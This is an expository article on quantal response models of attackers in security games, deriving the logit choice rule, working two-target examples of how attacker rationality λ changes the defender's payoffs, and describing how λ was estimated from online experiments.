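# Quantal response models of attackers in security games, and how attacker rationality changes payoffs

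## Security games and the noisy attacker

A security game is a mathematical model in which a defender has too few guards to protect every target at once, and an attacker, who has watched how the defender uses them, picks one target to strike. The defender might be an airport police force, a coast guard or a team of park rangers. The best-known early application was at Los Angeles International Airport, where a program called ARMOR began to randomise the checkpoints on the approach roads in 2007. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, describes how the US Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard later adopted similar systems.

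Most of the early systems assumed an attacker who never makes a mistake. In the quantal response model, the attacker chooses better targets more often than worse ones, and a single number, λ, sets how strongly payoffs affect the choice. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows without limit the probability of picking the best target approaches 1. The value of λ matters to the defender because guards placed to stop a flawless attacker may be in the wrong places for one who makes mistakes, and vice versa.

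### The game

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) describes a defender with three guards and eight targets. The defender can post the guards in 56 ways and mix these in any proportions, but the expected payoffs depend only on eight numbers, the probabilities x_i that a guard protects each target i. These probabilities are called the coverage, and their sum can't exceed the number of guards. Working with the coverage instead of the 56 assignments is exact if any guard can protect any target. If a patrol can only protect certain pairs of targets, some coverages within this limit can't be produced by any schedule.

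Each target carries four payoffs. If the attacker strikes target i and finds no guard, the attacker gets a reward R_a(i) and the defender suffers a penalty P_d(i). If a guard is there, the attacker suffers a penalty P_a(i) and the defender gets R_d(i). Averaging over the chance of meeting a guard gives each side's expected payoff from an attack on that target:

U_a(i) = x_i·P_a(i) + (1 − x_i)·R_a(i)

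U_d(i) = x_i·R_d(i) + (1 − x_i)·P_d(i)

The model requires R_a(i) > P_a(i) and R_d(i) > P_d(i), so extra coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The game can still be general-sum, meaning that one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. The target an attacker most wants may therefore be one whose loss would do the defender little harm.

Sinha and colleagues give a small general-sum example with four targets and two guards:

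| Target | Attacker, no guard | Attacker, guard present | Defender, no guard | Defender, guard present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | −5 | −10 | −2 |

### Why the defender commits first, and to a lottery

An attacker can watch a site for weeks and learn how often guards visit each target, though not where they will be on a given day. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing its own.

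A fixed posting is a poor commitment against an attacker who can observe it. If the defender in the example keeps the two guards permanently at targets 3 and 4, the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender loses 2 points. With any other fixed posting, the defender loses 3 or 10 points.

The defender does better by randomising. The optimal coverage in the example is one half for target 1, one third for target 2, one half for target 3 and two thirds for target 4, which uses exactly two guards. The attacker's expected payoff is then zero at every target. At target 4, for instance, the attacker has a two-thirds chance of losing 5 and a one-third chance of winning 10. The defender's expected payoff still depends on which target is attacked, with an average loss of 0.5 points at target 1 and about 4.67 at target 4.

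The standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker plays a best response, choosing a target with the highest U_a under the coverage and breaking any tie in the defender's favour. The defender picks the coverage that does best against such an attacker. The attacker therefore chooses target 1, and the defender expects to lose only 0.5.

The assumption that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour can be justified, because the defender can remove the tie by covering target 1 with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5. The attacker then expects 0.02 points there and no more than zero anywhere else, so a perfectly rational attacker strictly prefers target 1, and the defender's loss is 0.51. With a smaller reduction in coverage, the loss comes as close to 0.5 as the defender likes. This argument holds for an attacker who will act on a difference of 0.02 points,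 but it is much weaker for a person glancing at eight gates on a screen or a poacher deciding where to walk.

### The logit choice rule

The idea of noisy choice predates its use in game theory. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to work by the psychologists Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959. Both studied experiments in which subjects judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. Subjects were usually right but wavered when the difference was small.

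Luce's simplest rule makes the probability of choosing an option equal to its intensity divided by the sum of all the intensities. Put payoffs in place of intensities and two problems appear. The rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, as an attacker's often are, and adding the same constant to every payoff changes the choice probabilities, although it changes nothing about which option is better or by how much. Replacing each payoff by an exponential cures both, and leaves room for a parameter that controls the noise. Applied to the attacker in a security game, the result is the logit form of quantal response:

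q_i = exp(λ·U_a(i)) / Σ_k exp(λ·U_a(k))

Here q_i is the probability that the attacker strikes target i, and the sum runs over all targets.

To see the formula at work, take the four-target game again and let the defender ignore the differences between targets, covering each of them half the time. The attacker's expected payoffs are then 0, −1, 0 and 2.5, and the choice probabilities come out as follows:

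| Target | U_a | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 16.4% | 0.7% |
| 2 | −1 | 25% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 16.4% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 25% | 57.2% | 98.6% |

The defender's expected payoff against these three attackers is −2.38, −3.91 and −5.93. A perfectly rational attacker would lower it to −6, so an attacker with λ = 2 does nearly all the damage this coverage allows.

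Economists applied the rule to decisions such as which route to drive to work. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, surveys that work and points out that a single person whose tastes fluctuate from one choice to the next is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different tastes, each choosing once. The noise in quantal response can therefore represent one attacker's mistakes, or many attackers who each know what they want but have preferences the defender has not measured. A low value of λ, usually called the "rationality parameter", is therefore not by itself evidence that attackers are irrational.

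McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought quantal response into game theory. In their model, every player chooses noisily and expects the others to do the same. In equilibrium, these expectations match the players' actual choice probabilities. As the noise shrinks to zero, equilibria of the logit version approach Nash equilibria, in which each player best-responds to the others.

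### Where the formula comes from

The exponentials follow from assumptions about the attacker's mistakes. Suppose the attacker perceives each target's payoff with an error, as U_a(i) + ε_i, and picks whichever target looks best. Suppose also that the errors are independent and follow the same extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, for which the probability that ε_i is at most z is exp(−e^(−λz)).

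The proof that Bierlaire sets out in *Derivation of the logit model* reduces the choice among many targets to a choice between two. Fix target i and ask how good the best of its rivals looks. The probability that every rival looks no better than z is the product of the separate probabilities, and because each has the form of a double exponential, the product does too:

exp(−e^(−λz)·S), where S = Σ_(k≠i) exp(λ·U_a(k))

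So the best rival behaves exactly like one target with true payoff U* = (1/λ)·ln S and an error of the same kind. The attacker chooses i when its perceived payoff beats that of this composite rival. The difference between two such errors follows the logistic distribution, which gives

q_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ·(U_a(i) − U*))) = exp(λ·U_a(i)) / (exp(λ·U_a(i)) + S)

and the denominator is the sum over all targets, as in the logit formula.

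The economists Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok objected in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in a game. They were right about the general form of the theory, which lets the errors follow any pattern. If a bad option's errors are usually large and positive, balanced by a rare large negative one, the model predicts that players will choose it most of the time. Goeree and colleagues answer that the objection no longer applies if the errors are independent and identically distributed, because equally good options must then be equally likely to be chosen and a better option can never be less likely than a worse one. That answer seems right for the logit attacker model, which an experimenter could easily refute by finding people who reliably prefer the worse of two targets.

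### Noise on one side only

In McKelvey and Palfrey's model, all players make mistakes. Security game models usually add noise only to the attacker's choices, and Yang and colleagues offer two reasons. The defender chooses coverage with a computer program that can work out the best plan, and because the attacker sees the coverage before choosing, random error in the defender's plan can only lower the defender's payoff. Seeing the coverage first also means the attacker doesn't need the kind of reasoning described by level-k models of human play, which specify how many steps of "what does the other side think I will do?" a person can manage.

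Both reasons concern how the defender chooses a plan and have little bearing on whether guards arrive late or skip a post. The error-free defender is therefore a simplification that fits planning better than actual patrols.

When the attacker is noisy and the defender optimises exactly, the natural solution is the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) defines it, for a given λ, as the commitment that maximises the defender's expected payoff when the attacker follows the logit rule. In the notation above, the defender chooses x to maximise Σ_i q_i·U_d(i), where every q_i depends on x.

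The definition needs no rule for ties, because targets with equal U_a get equal probability at every λ. Each coverage therefore produces exactly one response, which changes smoothly as coverage changes. In the four-target game, the strong Stackelberg coverage equalises the attacker's payoffs, so a quantal attacker strikes each target a quarter of the time at any λ, and the defender loses about 2.08 points on average instead of 0.5.

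As λ tends to infinity, the value of the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium still converges to that of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Rahman and colleagues prove this on the condition that the defender can get as close as desired to the strong value with commitments that leave the attacker a single best response, such as the 0.49 coverage of target 1. The smoother model is harder to solve because the defender's objective can have several local peaks. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by running a local search from 300 random starting points and keeping the best result.

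### λ has units

The logit formula contains payoffs only in the product λ·U_a, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, and choice probabilities stay the same only if λ is halved to compensate. In the example with equal coverage, an attacker with λ = 0.5 strikes target 4 about 57% of the time. If the same game is written in half-points, so that 2.5 becomes 5, λ = 0.5 gives about 84% instead, and λ must be 0.25 to describe the same attacker.

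In the present notation, Bierlaire's formula for the variance of the attacker's errors is π²/(6λ²), so their standard deviation is about 1.28/λ, in the same units as the payoffs. Yang and colleagues used λ = 0.76, fitted to earlier experimental data, in games with rewards from 1 to 10 points and penalties from −1 to −10, which implies a typical error of about 1.7 points per target. In a game scored from 0 to 1, the same λ would describe an attacker whose errors are larger than the whole range of payoffs. In a game with payoffs in the thousands of dollars, entered in single dollars, it would describe an almost perfect attacker. Values of λ from two studies can therefore be compared only when the payoffs are on a common scale.

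Even after payoffs are converted to a common scale, a λ measured with small sums in a laboratory might mislead about an attacker playing for much larger ones. With λ fixed, the logit rule predicts that people will pick the higher-paying option more consistently when the stakes are raised. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999) tested this prediction in two-player games with two options each, and their data gave it little support. A version of the model in which λ varies from person to person fitted significantly better.

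### Two identical targets

In the logit model, the ratio of the probabilities of attacking targets i and j is exp(λ·(U_a(i) − U_a(j))), because the sum in the denominator cancels. The odds between two targets therefore depend only on λ and the attacker's utilities for those two targets. Luce called this property independence from irrelevant alternatives, and it causes problems when some targets resemble each other.

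Suppose a port has a fuel depot and a ferry terminal that are equally attractive to an attacker under the current coverage. The logit rule sends half of the attacks to each. The port then opens a second ferry terminal, identical to the first, with the same coverage. The rule now sends a third of the attacks to each target. But an attacker who first chooses between fuel and ferries, and then between the two ferry terminals, would still attack the depot half of the time. Changing λ cannot fix this, because the three payoffs are equal and λ only scales differences between payoffs.

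In McFadden's version of the puzzle, a child chooses between a pony and a bicycle, and is then also offered a second bicycle of another colour. The economist Gérard Debreu had already raised the objection to Luce's rule in 1960. The problem comes from assuming that errors are independent. Whatever makes an attacker overrate one ferry terminal, perhaps a grudge against the ferry company, will probably make the attacker overrate the other as well. The logit answer is reasonable when the targets are distinct and the attacker's errors about them are unrelated.

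In security games, the problem gets worse as the number of targets increases. Mai and Sinha (2022), in *Choices Are Not Independent*, consider poachers in a large forest with thousands of possible places to strike. They argue that it is more natural to assume a poacher picks a part of the forest and then a spot within it. Under the plain logit rule, predictions can depend on how an analyst draws the map. If one area is divided into ten cells and another into two, with the same attacker payoff in every cell, the first area draws five sixths of the predicted attacks.

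Their remedy is the nested logit model, in which the attacker chooses a group of targets and then a target inside it. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* had shown how such a model can range between two extremes, depending on a parameter that measures how similar the options in a group are. At zero similarity the model reduces to the ordinary logit rule, and in the limit of complete similarity two identical options count as one, which restores the depot's half. In Mai and Sinha's simulations the nested model worked better for the defender when there were many related targets, though the best coverage against it is harder to compute. The plain logit attacker remains the usual choice in security games, partly because one parameter is much easier to estimate than several.

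## A two-target game worked by hand

The smallest game that can show how payoffs change with λ has two targets and one guard. Target 1 is worth 6 points and target 2 is worth 3. An attacker gains the full value of an unguarded target and gets 0 if caught. The defender loses what the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum and the defender's expected loss gives both sides' payoffs.

If the guard stands at target 1 with probability x and at target 2 the rest of the time, the attacker's expected payoffs are

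U_a(1) = 6(1 − x) and U_a(2) = 3x

The attacker's expected payoffs from the two targets are equal at x = 2/3, where each is 2. The defender's expected loss is then 2 whichever target the attacker picks, so it is the same for every λ, from a random attacker to a perfectly rational one. At any other x, one target gives the attacker more than 2, and a perfectly rational attacker would choose it. So x = 2/3 is also the maximin defence, the coverage that maximises the defender's worst-case expected payoff, and here it coincides with the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

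### The best defence against a known λ

Under the equalising defence, a logit attacker strikes each target half the time. At these equal rates, an hour of guarding prevents twice as much loss at target 1 as at target 2. The defender therefore gains by shifting some guarding time to target 1, until the attacker's growing preference for target 2 cancels the gain from shifting more.

To find where to stop, write d for the amount by which target 2 outpays target 1. Since d = 3x − 6(1 − x) = 9x − 6, the two payoffs are 2 − 2d/3 and 2 + d/3. The logit rule sends the attacker to target 2 with probability s = 1/(1 + exp(−λd)), and the expected loss works out as

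(1 − s)(2 − 2d/3) + s(2 + d/3) = 2 + d·(s − 2/3)

Here s depends on λ and d only through their product, t = λd. Replacing d by t/λ gives

loss = 2 + (1/λ)·t·(s − 2/3)

The factor 1/λ now stands outside, so the same t is best at every λ. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives s − 2/3 + t·s·(1 − s) = 0, which has the solution t ≈ 0.340 and s ≈ 0.584. In terms of the original quantities,

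best x ≈ 2/3 + 0.038/λ

smallest loss ≈ 2 − 0.028/λ

The formula for x reaches 1 at λ ≈ 0.113. Below that value the guard never leaves target 1, and the loss is 3/(1 + exp(−3λ)). At λ = 0 this is 1.5, because half of the attacks go to target 2, where all of them succeed.

| λ | Best x | Chance that the attacker strikes target 1 | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.500 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 46.3% | 1.612 |
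| 0.1 | 1 | 42.6% | 1.723 |
| 0.2 | 0.855 | 41.6% | 1.860 |
| 0.5 | 0.742 | 41.6% | 1.944 |
| 1 | 0.704 | 41.6% | 1.972 |
| 2 | 0.686 | 41.6% | 1.986 |
| 5 | 0.674 | 41.6% | 1.994 |

Between a random attacker and a perfect one, the loss rises by half a point in all, and almost nine tenths of that rise comes before λ = 0.5. An attacker with λ = 0.5 is still quite erratic. The standard deviation of the errors is about 2.6 points, nearly as much as the whole difference in value between the two targets, and yet this attacker does almost as much damage as one who makes no mistakes. (As always, these λ values belong to this payoff scale.)

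The attack frequencies in the third column stay constant from λ ≈ 0.113 upward, even as the attacker becomes more rational, because the defender responds by narrowing the gap between the attacker's two payoffs. The gap shrinks as 0.34/λ, which exactly offsets the attacker's greater sensitivity to it.

A two-target game can be solved by hand, but with many targets a search for the best coverage can stop at a local peak. *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games* (Yang, Ordonez and Tambe, 2012) avoids this with an algorithm called GOSAQ. It tries a value r for the defender's payoff and checks whether any coverage achieves at least r. If so, it raises r, and otherwise it lowers r, halving the interval each time. The check becomes convex, with a single optimum, after a change of variable from x_i to exp(−λ(R_a(i) − P_a(i))·x_i). The answer is then within any chosen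 tolerance of the true optimum. This guarantee fails when schedules restrict which targets a guard can combine, because the restriction is no longer convex in the new variables.

### The price of a wrong guess

The calculations so far assume that the defender knows λ. Suppose instead that the defender plans for an assumed λ that differs from the attacker's true λ. A perfectly rational attacker attacks target 2, where the payoff is 2 + d/3, so a defender who plans for an assumed λ of at least 0.113 loses about 2 + 0.113/λ, where λ is the assumed value. If the assumed λ is 0.5, the loss is 2.227. The table gives the defender's realised loss for several combinations of assumed and true λ.

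| Assumed λ | x | True λ = 0 | True λ = 0.5 | True λ = 1 | True λ = 2 | Perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.500 | 2.453 | 2.858 | 2.993 | 3.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.742 | 1.887 | 1.944 | 1.998 | 2.088 | 2.227 |
| 1 | 0.704 | 1.943 | 1.958 | 1.972 | 1.999 | 2.113 |
| 2 | 0.686 | 1.972 | 1.975 | 1.979 | 1.986 | 2.057 |
| Infinite | 0.667 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

The defence built for λ = 0.5 leaves the defender 0.056 points better off than the equalising defence if the attacker's λ is 0.5. If the attacker is perfectly rational, it leaves the defender 0.227 points worse off, a loss four times as large as that gain. The most it can gain is 0.113 points, against a purely random attacker, which is half of what it can lose. These ratios are the same for every assumed λ above 0.113, because the gains and losses all shrink in proportion to 1/λ.

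Overestimating λ does less harm than underestimating it. With a true λ of 1, a defender who assumes 0.5 loses 0.026 more than necessary, while one who assumes 2 loses only 0.007 more. The same asymmetry appears in numerical studies of how to divide a security budget among cities. The equalising defence still gives up half a point against a truly random attacker. A defence built for an assumed λ beats the equalising one as long as the true λ is less than about 2.04 times the assumed value. At that point λd = ln 2, the attacker strikes target 2 two thirds of the time, and the loss is back at 2.

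*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) measures this trade-off with two quantities. A strategy's gain is how much more than the value of the game it earns against the noisy opponent, and its exploitability is how much less than that value it can earn against a perfectly rational one. In the two-target game, the best defence for a known λ has a gain of 0.028/λ and an exploitability of 0.113/λ. For large games, one of the paper's methods limits exploitability by training a strategy against an opponent who is noisy with some probability p and perfectly rational otherwise. In tests on random zero-sum games, strategies trained this way were less exploitable than those from the other opponent-modelling methods, and still gained more than the standard equilibrium strategy.

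Suppose the defender believes that the attacker follows the logit rule with probability p and is perfect otherwise. Raising d slightly above zero then changes the expected loss at the rate −2/3 + p/2 + (1 − p) = 1/3 − p/2. This is negative, meaning the change reduces the loss, only if p is more than 2/3. So a defender who believes there is at least a one-in-three chance of a perfect attacker should keep the equalising defence, however randomly the logit attacker chooses.

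A defender with the right λ can also go wrong by ignoring that attack frequencies change with coverage. Such a defender might watch how often each target is attacked, treat those frequencies as fixed, and move the guard to wherever it saves most. This process can settle only where the guard saves equally much at both targets, which requires 6(1 − s) = 3s, so s = 2/3. The loss there is exactly 2, no better than under the equalising defence, and the exploitability is 0.231/λ, twice that of the proper optimum. Milec and colleagues call this resting point a quantal Nash equilibrium, and they construct a game in which it gives the defender a lower payoff than the ordinary Nash strategy (1.637 against 1.644 at λ = 1). In a zero-sum game, committing first brings no advantage over choosing simultaneously against a perfect opponent, but it can against a noisy one.

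### Why payoffs level off

For a fixed defence, the effect of λ has a simple general formula. Write Ū_a for the attacker's average payoff, Σ_i q_i·U_a(i), and differentiate the logit rule with respect to λ:

dq_i/dλ = q_i·(U_a(i) − Ū_a)

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proves this for choice among options in general. As λ rises, a target is attacked more often if its payoff to the attacker is above the attacker's current average, and less often if it is below. Attacks on the best target therefore always increase, and attacks on the worst always decrease. Attacks on a target in between can increase at first, then decrease once the average exceeds that target's payoff.

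Multiply each dq_i/dλ by U_a(i) and add up, and the attacker's payoff turns out to change at the rate

dŪ_a/dλ = Σ_i q_i·U_a(i)·(U_a(i) − Ū_a) = variance of U_a

where the variance is over the attacker's own choices. Multiply by U_d(i) instead, and the defender's payoff changes at a rate equal to the covariance of U_a and U_d over the same choices. A variance can't be negative, so against a fixed defence a sharper attacker never does worse.

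The same result is familiar in statistical physics, where the logit rule describes how particles spread over states of different energy and λ corresponds to an inverse temperature. *A Predictive Theory of Games* (Wolpert, 2018) develops the parallel at length, with moves in place of particle states and payoffs in place of energies.

The plateau follows from the variance formula. If the defender ignores the difference in value between the two targets and splits the guard's time evenly, the attacker's payoff is 3 at target 1 and 1.5 at target 2.

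| λ | Chance that the attacker strikes target 1 | Defender's loss | Rate at which the loss rises with λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.250 | 0.563 |
| 0.5 | 67.9% | 2.519 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 81.8% | 2.726 | 0.336 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 2.929 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 2.999 | 0.001 |

The last column is the variance. It is largest when the attacker spreads attacks evenly over targets with different payoffs, and close to zero when the attacker nearly always makes the same choice. By λ = 5 the attacker makes hardly any mistakes, so more rationality has almost no effect. Under the equalising defence, the curve is flat because the targets have equal payoffs. The variance is therefore zero at every λ, even though the attacker's choices vary as much as they can.

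How far can a noisy attacker fall short of the best target? For n targets, the shortfall is at most ln(n)/λ. The proof uses the function

L(λ) = ln Σ_i exp(λ·U_a(i))

Its first derivative is the attacker's average payoff and its second derivative is the variance, a calculation that appears in the appendix of *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026). The variance is never negative, so L is convex and lies above all its tangent lines. Take the tangent at λ and follow it back to zero. Its height there is L(λ) − λ·Ū_a, which can't exceed L(0) = ln(n). And L(λ) is at least λ times the best payoff, because the sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term. Together these give

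λ·(best payoff) − λ·Ū_a ≤ ln(n)

and dividing by λ finishes the proof. *Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning* (2024) contains a close relative of this argument, with the tangent taken in the payoffs instead of in λ. The guarantee itself is older. *Optimal Approximation -- Smoothness Tradeoffs for Soft-Max Functions* (2020) credits it to Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar, who used the logit rule to protect the privacy of data.

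The bound holds for any payoffs, so it is often loose. With the defence split evenly and λ = 1, the attacker falls short by 0.274 points, while the bound, ln(2)/λ, is 0.693. Milec and colleagues prove a tighter bound of 0.278/λ for two targets plus 0.368/λ for each additional target. It is lower than ln(n)/λ for up to six targets and almost exact here.

When one target is strictly best, the shortfall shrinks much faster than 1/λ. Let η be the gap between the best target and the runner-up. The chance of attacking any given worse target is at most exp(−λη), because its odds against the best target are no higher than that. Rahman and colleagues use this step in their convergence proof, where they bound the total chance of a mistake by (n − 1)·exp(−λη). In the evenly split defence η is 1.5, and at λ = 5 the shortfall is below a thousandth of a point, compared with a general bound of 0.139.

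For a fixed defence, the plateau begins once λ is a few times larger than 1/η. When the runner-up is nearly as good as the best target, the attacker's choice between them becomes predictable only at large λ, although in a zero-sum game that choice then has little effect on the defender's payoff.

### When a sharper attacker helps the defender

In a zero-sum game U_d = −U_a, so their covariance is minus the variance of U_a, and a fixed defence can only lose value as λ rises. This need not hold in general-sum games. Suppose that under some fixed coverage the attacker's payoffs at two targets are U_a = (2, 1) and the defender's are U_d = (−1, −5). The first target might be a statue that an attacker would very much like to deface, and the second a pumping station whose loss would hurt the whole town.

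| λ | Chance that the attacker strikes target 1 | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 | −3.00 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.73 | −2.08 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.88 | −1.48 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.99 | −1.03 |

Both sides gain as the attacker becomes more rational, because the attacker's mistakes put the pumping station in danger. The covariance is 4·q_1·(1 − q_1), which is positive at every finite λ. Like the variance, it falls to zero as λ grows, so the defender's payoff curve also flattens out, approaching its limit from below.

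With more than two targets, the defender's payoff can fall and then rise as λ increases. Suppose four targets have attacker utilities U_a = (0, 0, 4, 5), and the defender loses 10 points if the third target is attacked and 1 point if any other is. A random attacker hits the third target 25% of the time, and the defender loses 3.25 on average. As λ rises, the attacker starts avoiding the first two targets before distinguishing well between the last two. The share of attacks on the third target climbs to about 35% at λ = 0.42, where the defender loses 4.11. The share then falls, and the loss drops to 2.07 at λ = 2 and approaches 1 as λ grows further. The defender therefore loses most against a moderately rational attacker, and would miss this by comparing only random and perfectly rational attackers. In such a game, the defender can infer little from a plateau about the payoffs at lower values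 of λ.

### A defender who re-optimises

The general results so far hold the defender's coverage fixed while λ changes. The zero-sum result also holds when the defender chooses the best coverage at each λ. Take any λ₁ < λ₂ and the coverage that is best at λ₂. By the variance formula, this coverage earns the defender at least as much against the less rational attacker, at λ₁, as against the more rational one, at λ₂. The coverage that is best at λ₁ does at least as well against the less rational attacker. The defender's optimal value in a zero-sum game therefore never rises with λ.

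The envelope theorem gives the rate at which the defender's optimal payoff falls as λ rises. A small rise in λ affects this payoff directly, by changing the attacker's choices, and indirectly, by changing which coverage is best. The indirect effect drops out because a small shift in coverage away from an interior optimum has no first-order effect on the payoff. If the guard is already at target 1 all the time, a small rise in λ doesn't shift the coverage at all. The slope of the optimal payoff is therefore the covariance of U_a and U_d at the best coverage.

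In the two-target game, the defender's smallest loss is 2 − 0.028/λ, which rises with λ at the rate 0.028/λ². This matches the variance of the attacker's payoffs under the best coverage, d²·s·(1 − s), with d = 0.340/λ and s = 0.584. At λ = 0.5 the loss rises at a rate of 0.112 per unit of λ, whether or not the defender adjusts. Over larger changes, adjusting helps. When λ goes from 0.5 to 1, the loss grows by 0.054 if the defender keeps the same coverage and by 0.028 if the defender re-optimises.

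Security games need a robust version of the envelope theorem because the best coverage can jump from one local peak to another. Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal supplied one in 2002. As *Pure Exploration via Frank-Wolfe Self-Play* (2025) states it, the slope formula holds for any set of strategies, wherever the optimal value has a slope and the payoff of the chosen strategy is differentiable in the parameter. *The converse envelope theorem* (2019) gives the accumulated form, in which the slopes add up to the total change in value even if there are kinks along the way. In the two-target game, the half-point difference between a random attacker and a perfect one is the area under the variance curve from λ = 0 to infinity. The area beyond any given λ above 0.113 is 0.028/λ, so the payoff levels off more slowly than under the evenly split defence, where it does so exponentially. The best defence keeps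 the two targets nearly tied, so the attacker never stops making mistakes, though it loses less and less by them.

In general-sum games the covariance at the best coverage can have either sign, so even a defender who re-optimises may prefer a more rational attacker. This happens in the four-target example of Sinha and colleagues. Against a random attacker, the defender does best by keeping the two guards at targets 3 and 4, where they save the most, and loses 1.25 on average. Against a perfectly rational attacker the defender loses only 0.5, because coverage can steer the attacker to target 1. Coverage can't steer a random attacker, and steering a noisy one requires a gap between the attacker's payoffs. Rahman and colleagues point out that this gap has to be of order 1/λ to have much effect, which at low λ takes more coverage than the defender can spare. In a model of a computer network with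 decoys, they found that the optimal value first falls and then rises with λ.

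## Estimating attacker rationality in the laboratory

The best coverage in the two-target game depends on λ, but the game itself doesn't determine which value describes real attackers. Researchers estimated many of the values in use from the choices of people who played a browser game for small sums of money. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues reported the first experiments in a 2011 conference paper, *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, and Yang and colleagues added to them in their 2013 article.

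### The Guards and the Treasure

The game, called "The Guards and the Treasure", has eight gates, one for each terminal at Los Angeles International Airport. Three gates have guards behind them, and the player opens one gate without knowing which three are guarded. For each gate, the screen shows the probability of a guard, the reward if there is no guard and the penalty if there is one. In one published example, gate 1 has a guard 59% of the time. A player who opens it gains 8 points if it is unguarded and loses 3 if it is guarded, for an average gain of 1.51 points.

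The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Yang and colleagues admitted only workers who had completed more than 100 tasks with an approval rate above 95%.

Payoffs ranged from −10 to 10 points, which allowed too many combinations to test, so the researchers generated 1,000 payoff structures at random, sorted them into four groups by features such as the ratio of the attacker's rewards to the penalties, and took one from each group. They avoided structures for which the competing defences would have produced similar coverage. They took three more structures from an earlier experiment. This selection makes it easier to tell the defences apart, but the seven structures are not a random sample of security games, so a defence that wins in five of them might win in a larger or smaller share of games in general.

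### Fitting λ by maximum likelihood

Before testing any defences, the researchers needed a value of λ to plan for. They had 80 people play 35 games each, with five coverages for each of the seven payoff structures, which gave 2,800 choices. They then estimated λ as the value that made those choices most probable.

Suppose that N people play one game and N_i of them choose gate i. Under the logit rule, the probability of all their choices is a product of the q_i, and its logarithm is

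log L(λ) = λ·Σ_i N_i·U_a(i) − N·ln Σ_k exp(λ·U_a(k))

The derivative of the last sum's logarithm is the average payoff Ū_a that the model predicts, so

d(log L)/dλ = Σ_i N_i·U_a(i) − N·Ū_a(λ)

The fitted λ is the value at which the model's predicted average payoff equals the average payoff of the gates that people chose.

Differentiating again gives −N times the variance of U_a, which is never positive, so the log-likelihood is concave and a hill-climbing search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one. The log-likelihood for several games is the sum of the individual log-likelihoods, so it is concave too. The matching condition then applies only to the total, so the model can predict too high a payoff in some games and too low in others. If players do no better than random choice, the estimate is zero, and if they all choose the best gate, the estimate grows without limit.

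Yang and colleagues published the raw choices from their later test of the defences, which provide enough data for a worked example. The example uses the game in which the defender played the maximin coverage for the first payoff structure, with 86 participants.

| Gate | Coverage | Reward | Penalty | U_a | Logit prediction, λ = 0.45 | Players who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 10 | −7 | −2.58 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
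| 2 | 59% | 8 | −4 | 0.92 | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 24% | 3 | −6 | 0.84 | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 6% | 7 | −8 | 6.10 | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 52% | 6 | −4 | 0.80 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 6 | 34% | 7 | −2 | 3.94 | 16.1% | 27.9% |
| 7 | 18% | 8 | −9 | 4.94 | 25.2% | 10.5% |
| 8 | 32% | 2 | −3 | 0.40 | 3.3% | 0% |

The gates people chose were worth 4.57 points on average. Random choice would have averaged 1.92 and perfect choice 6.10. The logit rule gives an average of 4.57 at λ ≈ 0.45, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate for this game. Its standard error, 1/√(N × payoff variance), is about 0.06.

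The model fits the average exactly but fits some gates badly. Gate 7 is worth a point more than gate 6, so a logit attacker prefers it at every positive λ. But 24 people chose gate 6 and 9 chose gate 7, probably because an attacker caught at gate 7 loses 9 points, compared with 2 at gate 6. The same reversal appears with the three coverages that the researchers designed against quantal response attackers in this payoff structure. This consistent preference for the worse of the two gates contradicts the logit rule.

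A game can also give no information about λ. Under the perfect-rationality coverage for the same payoff structure, every gate is worth about 1.65 points to the attacker. The variance across gates is then practically zero, so the likelihood is flat.

### Two estimates, 0.55 and 0.76

Fitting λ to all 2,800 choices together gave 0.55. At that value, a gate worth one point more than another attracts 1.7 times as many players. The researchers had also fitted λ to older data and obtained 0.76, which makes the ratio 2.1.

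The older data came from *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010), in which engineering students at the University of Southern California tried to steal treasure from behind eight doors guarded by three pirates. The students started with 8 dollars, won or lost 15 cents per point, and took home $13.09 on average. In the main test, on Mechanical Turk, a point was worth one cent.

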